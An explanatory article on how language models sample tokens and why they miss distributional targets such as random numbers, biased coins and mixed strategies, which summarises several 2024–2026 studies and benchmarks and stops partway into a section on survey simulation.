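# Randomness, variety and exact length: output targets that language models miss when instructed

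## How a model draws an answer, and what it means to hit a target

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next piece is given the text so far, a separate step picks one, and the two steps repeat until the response ends. Most uses call for a right answer, or at least a good one, but some requests call for a random number from 1 to 100, "heads" 30% of the time, a different story on every visit, or exactly 200 words. Models trained to follow instructions can often restate such a request correctly and still fail to meet it. How they fail, and whether better wording could help, depends a great deal on whether the request concerns one response or the pattern over many.

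### How a prompt becomes a token

Models read and write text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a digit or a comma. Given a prompt, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. None of these steps is random, so the same network and prompt give the same distribution, apart from rounding differences between machines.

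Randomness enters at the next step, from outside the network. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes a language model as a next-token distribution paired with a sampling function, which takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. Suppose the distribution gives "heads" 0.7 and "tails" 0.3. The sampling function can assign numbers from 0 to 0.7 to "heads" and the rest to "tails". If a pseudo-random number generator supplies 0.42, the token is "heads", while 0.81 would give "tails". The program appends the token to the text, runs the network on the longer text and repeats with a new random number until it draws a token that marks the end.

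A standard language model has no internal random number generator, though its text can suggest otherwise. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reproduces the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, after a request for a random digit from 0 to 9. It includes the line "I imagine my internal random number generator spinning". The sampling function drew the tokens in that line in the usual way. As Jang, Kim and Lee put it in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the model supplies the probabilities and decoding (the general name for the picking step) supplies the randomness.

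Two settings alter the distribution before the draw. The first, temperature (T), divides every logit before the exponentiation. A T of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower T sharpens it, and a higher T flattens it. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 move to about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and to about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Temperature never changes which token ranks first. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

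Top-p, or nucleus sampling, cuts the distribution instead of reshaping it. AWS's *Request and Response*, a documentation page for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, gives the rule: go through the tokens from the most probable down, add up their probabilities, and cut off the rest once the total reaches p. The decoder then rescales the survivors so that they sum to 1. (A related setting, top-k, simply keeps the k most probable tokens.)

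This cut mostly removes junk from ordinary prose, but it can also make a rare outcome impossible. If a coin should land heads once in 200 calls, a model that matches those odds exactly gives tails a probability of 0.995 and heads 0.005. Both tokens survive when p is 0.999, but when p is 0.99, "tails" alone passes the threshold and heads never appears. Anthropic's *Release Notes* record that in 2025 the company lowered the default p in its programming interface from 0.999 to 0.99, to improve answer quality and reduce errors in tool use.

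Users cannot always adjust these settings. AWS lists a temperature range of 0 to 1 for Claude, which lets users sharpen the output distribution but not flatten it. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1.

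### The probability of an answer is not the probability of a token

An answer usually takes more than one token. To compute the probability that a model answers "17", Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, multiplies together the probability of each token given the tokens before it and the probability that the model then stops. Without the stopping probability, the figure for "1" would also count responses that go on to "17" when the model writes numbers digit by digit.

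To pick uniformly from 1 to 100, a model must give every number probability 1/100. Twelve of these numbers begin with 1 (1, 10 to 19, and 100), and eleven begin with each of the other digits (7 and 70 to 79, for example). A model that writes numbers one digit at a time must therefore choose its first digit slightly unevenly, with probability 12/100 for 1 and 11/100 for each digit from 2 to 9.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. The correct probability of a next token is the total target probability of the answers still possible after that token, divided by the total for all answers possible before it. In a uniform draw from 1 to 100, twelve answers remain after a first digit of 1. The model must stop there with probability 1/12 to give the answer 1. Two answers, 10 and 100, continue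 with a 0, so 0 needs probability 2/12. Each other digit needs 1/12. After "17" the model must stop, so the probability of answering 17 is 12/100 × 1/12 × 1 = 1/100, which matches the target.

A model can get this wrong without favouring any particular digit. If it picks each first digit equally often and stops there half the time, numbers below 10 make up 50% of its answers instead of 9%.

Temperature also causes trouble here because, as Ansari points out, it acts at every position rather than on finished answers. With the perfect digit probabilities above, lowering T to 0.5 raises 10 and 100 to about 1.9% each and lowers every other number to between 0.9% and 1.0%. This happens because the lower temperature amplifies the difference between the 2/12 probability for the digit 0 and the smaller probabilities of the alternatives. Applying the same temperature directly to the hundred answers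 would change nothing, since they are all equally probable.

A model can also write the same answer in different ways. "17" with and without a leading space are often different tokens, so Ansari adds the two probabilities together. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, use a more general method. They run every response through a parser that extracts its outcome, and define the probability of an outcome as the total probability of all responses that give it. Some responses give no valid outcome. Among the instruction-tuned models that Ansari kept for analysis, the probability of giving a bare number from 1 to 30 and then stopping ranged from 0.211 to nearly 1. The score depends on how a researcher treats the remaining probability. Arabi and colleagues count invalid responses as errors during training, but in evaluation they leave them out of the measured distribution and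 report their rate separately.

In models that reason before they answer, the link between token and answer is even less direct. Ansari found that the small model Qwen3-0.6B, in its default mode, put probability 0.99965 on a marker that opens a block of reasoning, which left almost none for a digit as the first token. The probability that such a model answers "17" is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could end in 17. The token that states the number may be close to certain once the reasoning is in place, but the answer could still vary from one run to the next because random draws shaped the reasoning.

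### Why repeated calls are independent draws

A call is one request to a model, with no memory of other requests. For a fixed prompt and fixed settings, the steps above give each possible answer a fixed probability. Each call starts from the same prompt with fresh random numbers and draws one answer according to those probabilities. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, treat such calls as independent draws from the same distribution, like rolls of a single, possibly loaded, die.

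When a model is asked to say "heads" 30% of the time and each answer comes from an independent call, no call has access to the earlier answers. The model therefore can't correct for a run of tails, as a person could. If the prompt stays the same, it will reach 30% heads in the long run only if the probability of heads is 0.30 on every call.

If a user asks for 1,000 draws in a single response (batch generation), each new entry depends on the earlier ones, so early entries can improve or worsen later ones. Zhao and colleagues test both batch generation and separate draws because a good list is no evidence that separate draws will be good.

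Real services fit the model of independent draws only approximately. Microsoft documents a request parameter that fixes the random numbers so that repeated requests "should return the same result", but adds that determinism is not guaranteed. Even greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers, can give different outputs on different hardware. Ansari ran identical models on two machines, and their top answers agreed in 117 of 125 cases. In the other eight, two candidates were presumably so close in probability that rounding decided between them. None of this lets a service count its earlier answers, though, and the loaded die is a good picture for most purposes.

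### What each stage of training adjusts

The probabilities themselves come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text; the result is a base model. Everything after that is post-training, and it turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one. The OLMo-2 models, which Jang and colleagues examine stage by stage, went through a typical sequence:

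- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses to instructions.
- Preference training raises the probability of responses that raters preferred over the alternatives. OLMo-2's version is direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- Reinforcement learning has the model generate responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. OLMo-2 uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right.

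None of these stages is designed to make a model's random draws fair. Baldelli and colleagues observe that pretraining optimises prediction of existing text, while post-training rewards success, compliance or preferred responses. Arabi and colleagues identify a more specific difficulty, which is that standard rewards score one response at a time, while a distribution is a property of many draws.

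### Per-response and distributional targets

The same mismatch applies to requests, which can set a per-response target or a distributional one. A per-response target is a requirement that anyone can check on a single response, while a distributional target sets how often each answer should occur over many calls. Khalifa and colleagues formalized a similar distinction for controlled text generation in 2021. Five requests illustrate the difference.

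| Request | Can one response settle it? | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|
| "Always output 5" | Yes: it is 5 or it is not | Per-response |
| "Write exactly 50 words" | Yes: count the words | Per-response |
| "List ten coin flips with three heads" | Yes: count the heads | Per-response |
| "Answer 'heads' 30% of the time" | No: heads and tails are both legitimate on any one call | Distributional |
| "Tell a different story each time" | No: a repeat needs two responses | Distributional, with no frequencies given |

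The request for a list of ten flips fixes only the number of heads, at three, though it is the example most likely to be mistaken for a request for randomness because it involves coins. Any of the 120 possible orders passes, including three heads followed by seven tails, and a model that printed the same order on every call would always pass. A real coin with a 30% chance of heads would fail nearly three times out of four, because ten flips of it give exactly three heads only about 27% of the time. Asking for each of the 120 orders to come up equally often would add a distributional target.

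Each response to the instruction "Always output 5" either obeys it or breaks it, so there is no need to describe the target as a distribution with all its probability on 5, although one could. Jang and colleagues tested this instruction on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got a 5 in all 200 calls.

Some prompts mix the two kinds. In another of their tests, GPT-4o was told to output 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It returned 1 in all 200 calls. Every response therefore kept the rule against 2, 3 and 4, which a single response can satisfy. The half-and-half split exists only across calls, and GPT-4o missed it completely.

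Stories have the loosest target. The user states no frequencies and wants diversity, meaning many different answers over repeated calls. Independent calls cannot guarantee a story that is literally "different each time". Even if the model draws from 1,000 equally likely stories, 40 calls will more often than not produce at least one repeat.

### Measuring the miss

For a distributional target, the question after a few hundred calls is how far the observed frequencies lie from the requested ones. The usual measure is total variation (TV) distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities:

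TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Ansari interprets it as the share of probability assigned to the wrong answers.

Suppose the target is A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model always outputs A. Its probabilities are off by 0.30 on A and 0.30 on B, and half the sum is a TV of 0.30. Now suppose the target is uniform over 1 to 5 and the model always outputs 3. Its probability is 0.80 too high for 3 and 0.20 too low for each of the other four numbers, so the TV is half of 0.80 + 0.80, or 0.80. Neither model varies its answer at all, yet one scores 0.30 and the other 0.80. A TV of 0.30 can therefore look like a mild error even when the model has completely failed to vary. GPT-4o behaved similarly in tests by Jang and colleagues. It output only A for the 70/30 target, a TV of 0.30, and repeated one number in 94.3% of calls for the uniform target,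 a TV of 0.743.

The effect of chance also has to be subtracted from the score. A perfect sampler that draws A with probability 0.70 will rarely produce exactly 140 A's in 200 calls. It misses by about five on average, for an average TV of about 0.026. This sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of calls, so halving it takes four times as many calls. It also grows with the number of possible answers. With 200 perfectly uniform draws from 1 to 100, about 13 of the numbers never come up, and the average TV is roughly 0.27. Without the correction, this perfect sampler would look about as bad as the totally collapsed one that scored 0.30 above.

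Arabi and colleagues deal with this by reporting excess TV, which is the measured value minus what a perfect sampler would average over the same number of draws. Ansari avoids the noise by computing answer probabilities directly, which requires access to the model's internal probabilities. To check the method, Ansari also ran the same analysis on two genuine random number generators, which scored 0.004 and 0.009 at 200,000 draws.

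A goodness-of-fit test checks only whether a perfect sampler would plausibly produce a mismatch this large. For discrete answers, the common choice is the chi-square test, which compares how often each answer occurred with how often it should have. For continuous values, such as decimals between 0 and 1, it is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two distributions in the share of values at or below any given point. Zhao and colleagues fail a model when the p-value is below 0.01, so a perfect sampler would fail about one test in a hundred. They chose a strict threshold because with 1,000 draws these tests start to flag deviations too small to matter.

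The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far off wrong answers are by multiplying each bit of misplaced probability by the distance it would have to move. Against a uniform target on 1 to 5, always outputting 3 gives a distance of 1.2 and always outputting 5 gives 2.0, although the TV distance is 0.80 in both cases.

All of these measures depend only on frequencies, not order. This is fine for independent calls, where order carries no information, but it is a problem for lists. A single response that strictly alternates heads and tails matches a fair coin's frequencies exactly, even though its order is obviously not random.

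## Asking for one random answer: uniform picks, biased coins and mixed strategies

"Pick a random number from 1 to 100" is one of the simplest distributional targets a user can set. A single call cannot show whether a model meets it, because any number in the range is a valid answer. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a request of this kind 200 times. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls, and 85 of the 100 numbers never came up. In 200 uniform random draws, about 13 numbers would be missing on average.

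### Favourite numbers

A shorter range made the picks more skewed. GPT-4o picked 7 in 97% of calls when choosing a number from 1 to 10. It answered heads in 85% of coin flips and chose G in 47% of requests for a random letter. Its decimals between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76, a range that would contain only about half of uniform picks.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* explains the popularity of 42 by suggesting that the number is probably common in training text. But Jang and colleagues showed that the bias isn't limited to one number. When they added "Do not pick 42" to the prompt, GPT-4o never picked 42, but it picked 37 in 52% of the calls. When they banned 7, 71% of the picks were 3. Banning G worked better, though the picks were still well short of uniform. The new favourite, K, took only about 16% of them, and 22 of the 25 remaining letters appeared.

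Jang and colleagues then ran the 1-to-100 request on five more models, again with 200 calls each.

| Model | Favourite | Share of calls | Different numbers seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |

GPT-5.4 did better than the other models, and its picks were varied enough for something like a party game. They still weren't uniform, since 73 came up 22 times in 200 calls instead of about twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number on every call.

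Models are more likely to share a top answer when the range is short. Ansari compared 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and prompting condition. The top answer was 3 in 30 combinations for the range 1 to 5, and 7 in 28 for the range 1 to 10. For 1 to 100, the agreement mostly disappeared. The most common top answer was 42, while 73 led in six combinations, 47 in two and 37 in one. An earlier study by Coronado-Blázquez, which Ansari summarises, made 75,600 calls to six models in seven languages and found 37, 47 and 73 on top, with no mention of 42. Predicting a pick from 1 to 100 therefore requires knowing which model is making it.

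The order of the options matters too. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, models asked to pick uniformly from the list left, right, up, down, fire favoured "up". When the researchers changed the order to up, down, left, right, fire, the models favoured "left" and "right". The third item was a favourite both times. Gemini models also tended to make C, again the third option, the correct answer when asked to write a multiple-choice question with four options. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a preference for particular words can't explain the change from "up" to "left".

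The same paper reports goodness-of-fit tests on four models (two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, plus Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro), with 1,024 calls per test. The targets were a uniform digit, a uniform decimal between 0 and 1, and a bell curve. Every p-value was below 10⁻⁴¹. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models on 15 distributions, with 1,000 calls for each pairing of model and distribution, and ten of the 11 models passed none of the tests. These results are very strong evidence against fair sampling. They are less informative about the size of the error, because with a thousand draws even a moderate bias produces a tiny p-value.

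Most of the models in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reason in writing before they answer, but the reasoning seems to do little to make their picks fairer. According to one summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking, a random number generator had produced a 3, but the model answered 8. Removing the reasoning doesn't help either. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B picked 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

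### Biased coins

When a prompt asks for a uniform pick, the model has no reason to prefer one answer, so it may default to a habitual one. With a biased coin, the prompt specifies which side is more likely. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise. They made 100 separate calls for each value of p and plotted the share of 1s against p. If a model followed the instruction, the plot would be a straight diagonal line.

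When asked to answer "1" with a given probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did so below 50% and almost always did above 50%. At a requested 45%, it answered "1" in 2 calls out of 100. Raising the temperature to its maximum did not change this pattern. Yang and Zhang then tested seven other models at values between 45% and 55%, and all of them made the same jump, answering "0" on nearly every call when asked for "1" 49% of the time.

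Always giving the likelier answer is the right policy for guessing an outcome, rather than generating a random one. Someone who earns a dollar for each correct guess about a 70/30 coin should name the likelier side every time, and will be right 70% of the time. Someone who mixes guesses 70/30 will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer produced or strengthened this behaviour in models. That explanation fits the step, but it remains a guess because their experiments don't compare models before and after such training.

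Yang and Zhang also measured how much a model's word preferences affect its choices. For 11 pairs of words, such as sun and moon, they asked for an even split and tried both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" 98% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards "moon", and Qwen 3 mostly chose whichever word came first. These strong preferences disappeared once the requested split was uneven. When the favoured word's requested share was lowered from 50% to 49%, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped choosing it in all 11 pairs.

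This suggests a possible explanation for both the coin results and the favourite numbers. A model may pick the most likely answer and fall back on habit when several answers tie. When it is asked for a uniform pick from 1 to 100, all 100 numbers tie, so habit would determine the answer. This explanation is tentative, and GPT-5.4's fairly wide spread of numbers already fits it badly.

Jang and colleagues' target is another tie, with 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 all 200 times, which obeyed the ban but missed the even split. The researchers take this as evidence that the model can follow only the part of an instruction that applies to every response. The result alone can't prove that, because a model that ignored the instruction and answered 1 out of habit would have produced the same result.

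The swap test deals with this objection, though for a different target. With no instruction about frequencies, GPT-4o chose A over B in all 200 calls. It did the same when the target was 70% A and 30% B, so that result doesn't show whether the percentages had any effect. Jang and colleagues therefore reversed the target to 30% A and 70% B, and GPT-4o chose B in all 200 calls. The percentages clearly affect the output, but only by determining which option GPT-4o picks every time. A model that responded only to which percentage was larger would behave the same way.

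Asking GPT-4o for a 70/30 split moved its logits, the scores behind its answers, in the wrong direction. The gap between two logits converts directly into odds, and a 70/30 split needs a gap of about 0.85 (the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3). Without an instruction, the gap between the model's top two answers was 6.5, or odds of roughly 665 to 1. With the 70/30 instruction, the gap rose to 14.75, or about 2.5 million to 1, so the model favored a single answer even more strongly.

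Results are less consistent with three options. Yang and Zhang fixed the requested share of "1" at 40% and varied the share of "2" from 0% to 60%, with "0" taking the rest. If models always chose the likeliest option, they would answer "0" while the share of "2" was below 20%, "1" while it was between 20% and 40%, and "2" above that. In the middle range, all five models did answer "1" almost every time. Below 20%, however, they differed widely. When the shares were 50% for "0", 40% for "1" and 10% for "2", the frequency of "0" ranged from 0% in one model to 100% in another. Some models therefore didn't favor the likeliest option even when it led by ten points, although a two-point lead (51% against 49%) had been enough with two options. Yang and Zhang suspected a bias against the digit 0 or against one position in the list, and their later word-pair tests did find that most models prefer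 "1" to "0".

Yang and Zhang's claim that all current models behave like a step function on two-option requests was a fair summary of the eight they tested in 2025, but it is too strong for the models that followed. In Jang and colleagues' wider panel, the most frequent answer to a 70/30 request made up 77% of calls for GPT-5.4 and 83% for Llama 3.3 70B, against 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 99% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly fair on coin flips, with a TV distance of 0.055 where chance alone would give about 0.03. No model on the panel did well on every target. GPT-5.4, the best on several targets, missed a five-way target with a TV distance of 0.50 in one run.

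### Dice, failures and shuffled lists

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond coins and digits, with 448 problems that each ask for one outcome of a random process. Some problems name a distribution and its parameters. Others describe a situation and ask for one possible result, such as the number of failures an engineer finds when inspecting six components with different chances of failure. The set also includes short programs with random output, lists to shuffle, and events such as network delays.

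Their main score, KS@100, is the percentage of problems a model passes. For each problem, they call the model 100 times and use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare its answers with 10,000 draws from the true process. The model passes unless the p-value is below 0.0001. A genuine random number generator scores 100%.

This test is lenient. With these sample sizes, a p-value of 0.0001 corresponds to a gap of about 0.22 between the cumulative distributions, so a model fails only if the share of its answers at or below some value is wrong by at least around 22 percentage points. If the correct probabilities were 80% for 0 and 20% for 1, a model that always answered 0 would pass.

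Even so, no model reached 40%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored highest, at 32.64%, and in a separate run at a higher temperature it scored 39.57% on the text and code problems. The scores below also include KS@2 and KS@20, which apply the same test to 2 and 20 answers.

| Model | KS@2 | KS@20 | KS@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 94.87% | 77.15% | 32.64% |
| GPT-4o | 97.10% | 74.21% | 23.90% |
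| Qwen3.5 2B | 87.04% | 58.63% | 17.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.44% | 63.01% | 15.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.76% | 33.82% | 4.70% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 94.87% | 16.79% | 3.36% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives plausible answers one or two at a time but keeps repeating much the same ones. Small models do surprisingly well. Qwen3.5 2B, which has 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), scores about five times as high as the 397-billion-parameter model in the same family.

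Abaskohi and colleagues hypothesize that some large models do poorly because the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network, reduces variety. This is hard to reconcile with their ranking, because Nemotron 3 Super and DeepSeek V3.2 (21.73%) also use that design. Their other suggestion, that heavy training for precise reasoning suppresses varied output, is more plausible, though the benchmark can't isolate that effect.

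The ranking also depends heavily on the kind of problem. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that does badly overall, passed 59.09% of the real-world scenarios, whereas Nemotron 3 Super passed 3.33%. Abaskohi and colleagues attribute this to the narrow, nearly uniform outcomes in many of those scenarios, which would favor a model with loosely spread answers even if it hadn't understood the process. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of the shuffling problems, while several small models passed about 37%. But there are only about 20 of these problems, and the score depends only on which item comes first in the shuffled list.

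The main results come from models with reasoning switched off. Turning it on for the text and code problems raised KS@100 by 1.01 points for Nemotron 3 Super, 3.52 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2.30 for Qwen3-32B, but left Qwen3.5-35B at 3.27%. Qwen3.5-35B tended to repeat one number in its final answers even though its reasoning mentioned many. When Abaskohi and colleagues scored the numbers in the reasoning text instead, KS@20 rose from 17.09% to 47.49%. Most of that gain disappeared at KS@100, which was 5.78%, so the numbers in the reasoning were more varied than the final answers but still not well distributed.

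### A partial success from 2024

An older forum post from a research training programme, *Simple distribution approximation* (2024), reports a conflicting result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told that 100 independent queries were coming and asked to answer A in a given percentage of them and B in the rest. Both models roughly followed the requested percentage, GPT-4 more closely. Their token probabilities for A also rose with the requested percentage, along a slightly S-shaped curve. An S-curve is a smoothed step, so GPT-4 and the later models may share the same distortion to very different degrees.

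Unusually, the prompt ended with the start of the model's answer, "For this query, I choose (", so the next token was almost certain to be A or B. This could plausibly help, because it prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. A model that reasons first can settle on an answer along the way, which leaves nothing to randomise at the answer token.

GPT-4o's results count against this explanation. In Jang and colleagues' basic tests, it also answered directly, without reasoning, but gave A 200 times out of 200 for a 70/30 target. So an immediate answer isn't enough. The prefix could matter in some other way, perhaps by making the prompt look more like a document to continue than an instruction to carry out, but the post doesn't include a version without the prefix.

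Age is no better as an explanation. GPT-4o dates from the same year as the post, which leaves little time for a general decline. If newer models were steadily worse, GPT-5.4 should do worse than GPT-4o on every measure. It scores lower on KS@100, but Jang and colleagues found it far less collapsed. The cause could equally be something specific to GPT-4 or to the wording about 100 independent queries. Running the 2024 prompt on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with and without the prefix, would help a lot in identifying the cause. For now, the post is decent evidence that an instruction-tuned model can come close to a requested split on separate calls, at least for two options and one prompt.

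The post also reports a variation in which each prompt included the query's number. A model could then have met an 80% target without randomness by answering A on queries 1 to 80 and B on the rest. Neither model succeeded, because neither used the same rule from one call to the next.

### When the right answer is a mixture

In all of these tests except the implicit problems in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, the prompt supplies the distribution. In practice a model may have to work it out. Yang and Zhang took an example from RNA sequencing, which estimates how active genes are by counting short fragments called reads. Sometimes a read matches two similar genes equally well. They told the model that 1,000 other reads matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B, and asked it to assign one ambiguous read so that the final counts would mirror the true activity. The sensible policy is to choose A 40% of the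 time. All five models they tested worked this out but then chose B almost every time.

Suppose there are 500 such reads. Splitting them 40/60 between genes A and B gives totals of 1,200 and 1,800, which keeps the original ratio of 1.5. Assigning them all to B gives 1,000 and 2,000, which wrongly makes gene B look twice as active as gene A, even though each individual assignment is defensible.

In games, an opponent can exploit predictable choices. A mixed strategy, in game theory, is a plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* tests one with a security patrol. On each request, the model inspects one of four servers, and an attacker who has watched its past choices attacks one. The attack fails only if the model is inspecting that server.

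If the model inspects a server with probability p, an attack on that server succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the attacker does best by attacking the server with the smallest p. Four probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all exceed 1/4, so the smallest is at most 1/4 and the attacker can always succeed at least 75% of the time. Only a uniform patrol limits the attacker to 75%, because inspecting one server with probability above 1/4 leaves at least one other below 1/4.

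The prompt said that each server should be equally likely, so the models didn't have to work out the probabilities. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3 Flash chose so unevenly that an attacker who had learned its pattern would succeed 96.6% of the time. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, such an attacker would succeed 99.9% of the time, because each model inspected one of the servers only about once in a thousand calls. An attacker who picked servers at random would succeed 75% of the time against any patrol.

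Yang and Zhang's version of matching pennies requires some working out. Two players each choose Heads or Tails, and the model plays the Matcher, who wins when the choices agree. The stakes depend on the Matcher's own choice: Heads wins or loses $1.50, and Tails wins or loses $1.00. Let x be the probability that the Matcher plays Heads. If the opponent plays Heads, the Matcher's average gain in dollars is

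1.5x − 1(1 − x) = 2.5x − 1

and if the opponent plays Tails it is

−1.5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 − 2.5x.

One expression is the negative of the other, so unless both are zero, the opponent has a choice that makes the Matcher lose on average. Both are zero when x = 0.4, so the Matcher should play Heads 40% of the time and Tails 60%.

Yang and Zhang report that the models could work out the correct strategy in their reasoning but then failed to play it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 went back to always choosing the side with the larger share. The choices of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 varied irregularly with the share and matched neither that rule nor the correct mix.

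The prompt describes a one-time game, so always playing Tails is not necessarily a mistake. Against an opponent who plays Heads half the time (the opponent's own best mix), Heads and Tails both earn the Matcher an average of zero. Always playing Tails loses money when the opponent can predict it, for example after seeing the same model's answers in other games. The opponent then always plays Heads and wins a dollar every round.

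When Yang and Zhang presented a similar game as a business decision, the models mostly stopped looking for a mixed strategy. A start-up chooses between a luxury and an affordable product while a larger rival tries to match its choice. The start-up earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the two match. Choosing luxury with 60% probability guarantees the start-up an average of $6 million whatever the rival does. In the printed example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommends luxury because it expects the rival to block the more profitable affordable product. But a rival that anticipates this choice can block luxury, leaving the start-up with nothing.

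Other studies report similar results. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) studied rock-paper-scissors in *The Illusion of Randomness*. According to Abaskohi and colleagues, the models in that study could state the correct mix, but their choices stayed biased. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) returns to matching pennies and tests choosing a mix separately from carrying it out. Without a randomising tool, the models did badly at both. They played the same action nearly every time, and even when given a distribution to follow, they usually chose the likelier action.

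Their choices also changed with the order of the options and with the size of their own prize. In theory, changing only a player's own prize should make no difference, because the player's best mix is the one that leaves the opponent nothing to gain by switching, and that depends on the opponent's prizes. The human subjects in a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt also responded to their own prizes. The language-model paper also reports that an opponent needs relatively few observations of a model's choices to start earning more than fair play would allow, so the watchful attacker in the patrol game is a realistic assumption.

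## Describing a distribution, listing draws and making one draw

Ten flips of a fair coin can give anything from 0 to 10 heads. Five is the most likely count, with a probability of 252/1,024, or about 24.6%. A user could ask a model to write out the probability of every count, to list 1,000 simulated counts in one response, or to give one simulated count in each of 1,000 separate calls. Models tend to be good at describing a distribution, inconsistent at listing many draws in one response, and bad at making a single draw per call.

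Descriptions and lists have per-response targets. A reader can check the written probabilities against the formula, and check that roughly 246 of the 1,000 listed counts are fives. A model could pass both checks with the same response on every call. A single simulated count can be any number from 0 to 10, so making one draw per call is a distributional target. Collapse, the concentration of answers on one or a few outcomes, ruins separate draws but doesn't harm a description, because only one table of probabilities is correct.

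### Ten prompts for the same five targets

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five targets: a uniform pick from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven distributions over five numbers. They tried ten prompts on each. They used eight prompts to request one draw per call, with 200 calls per target. They used another to request a list of 20 draws, and pooled ten such lists. They used the last to request the probabilities, then made 200 draws from those probabilities with a numerical library.

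| What the prompt asked for | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| One draw, with no extra help | 0.52 |
| One draw, after a report of the model's earlier answers and how far they missed | 0.47 |
| One draw, after the user apologises for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| One draw, with the earlier answers attributed to "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| One draw, with an explicit warning about collapse | 0.52 |
| One draw, after 20 example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
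| One draw, after silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| One draw, computed from a random number that the model makes up | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| The probabilities | 0.03 |

A model that always gave a most likely answer would average 0.54 on these targets, and a perfect sampler would average about 0.04. GPT-4o therefore showed almost no variety when given the plain request, and the best single-draw prompt closed only about a fifth of the gap to a perfect sampler.

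The averages hide differences between targets. The warning about collapse cut the error on the 70/30 target from 0.300 to 0.125, but raised it from 0.600 to 0.780 on a target that gives 1 and 5 a probability of 40% each. Always answering 1 would score 0.600 on that target, so to do worse, GPT-4o must have overshot and given many answers of 2, 3 or 4, which should total only 20%. Silent reasoning worked fairly well for the fair coin (an error of 0.110) but made no difference on the 70/30 target.

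For the 70/30 target, GPT-4o was prompted to make up a number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. This works if the number is uniformly random. In 200 responses, however, every number was between 0.23 and 0.65, so the rule always gave A and the error stayed at 0.300.

Jang and colleagues call the gap between these eight prompts and the other two the KNOWS/DOES split, meaning that the model knows the distribution but can't act on it. The gap is real, but this experiment is weak evidence that the model knows the distribution, because every prompt states the target in numbers and a model can give the probabilities by copying them. The remaining 0.03 error is no more than chance would produce in the library's 200 draws.

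The list result also matched the uniform target more closely than random draws normally would. Its error was 0.000, so each of the five numbers filled exactly 40 of the 200 places. Fair random draws would come out that even about once in 28,500 tries.

### Predicting a survey

In a harder test, the prompt doesn't give the distribution. Some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents, which is called silicon sampling. They describe a person to the model, ask it a survey question, and repeat this with descriptions of other people to simulate a poll. Jang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from OpinionQA, a benchmark built on Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Each question had five ordered answers.

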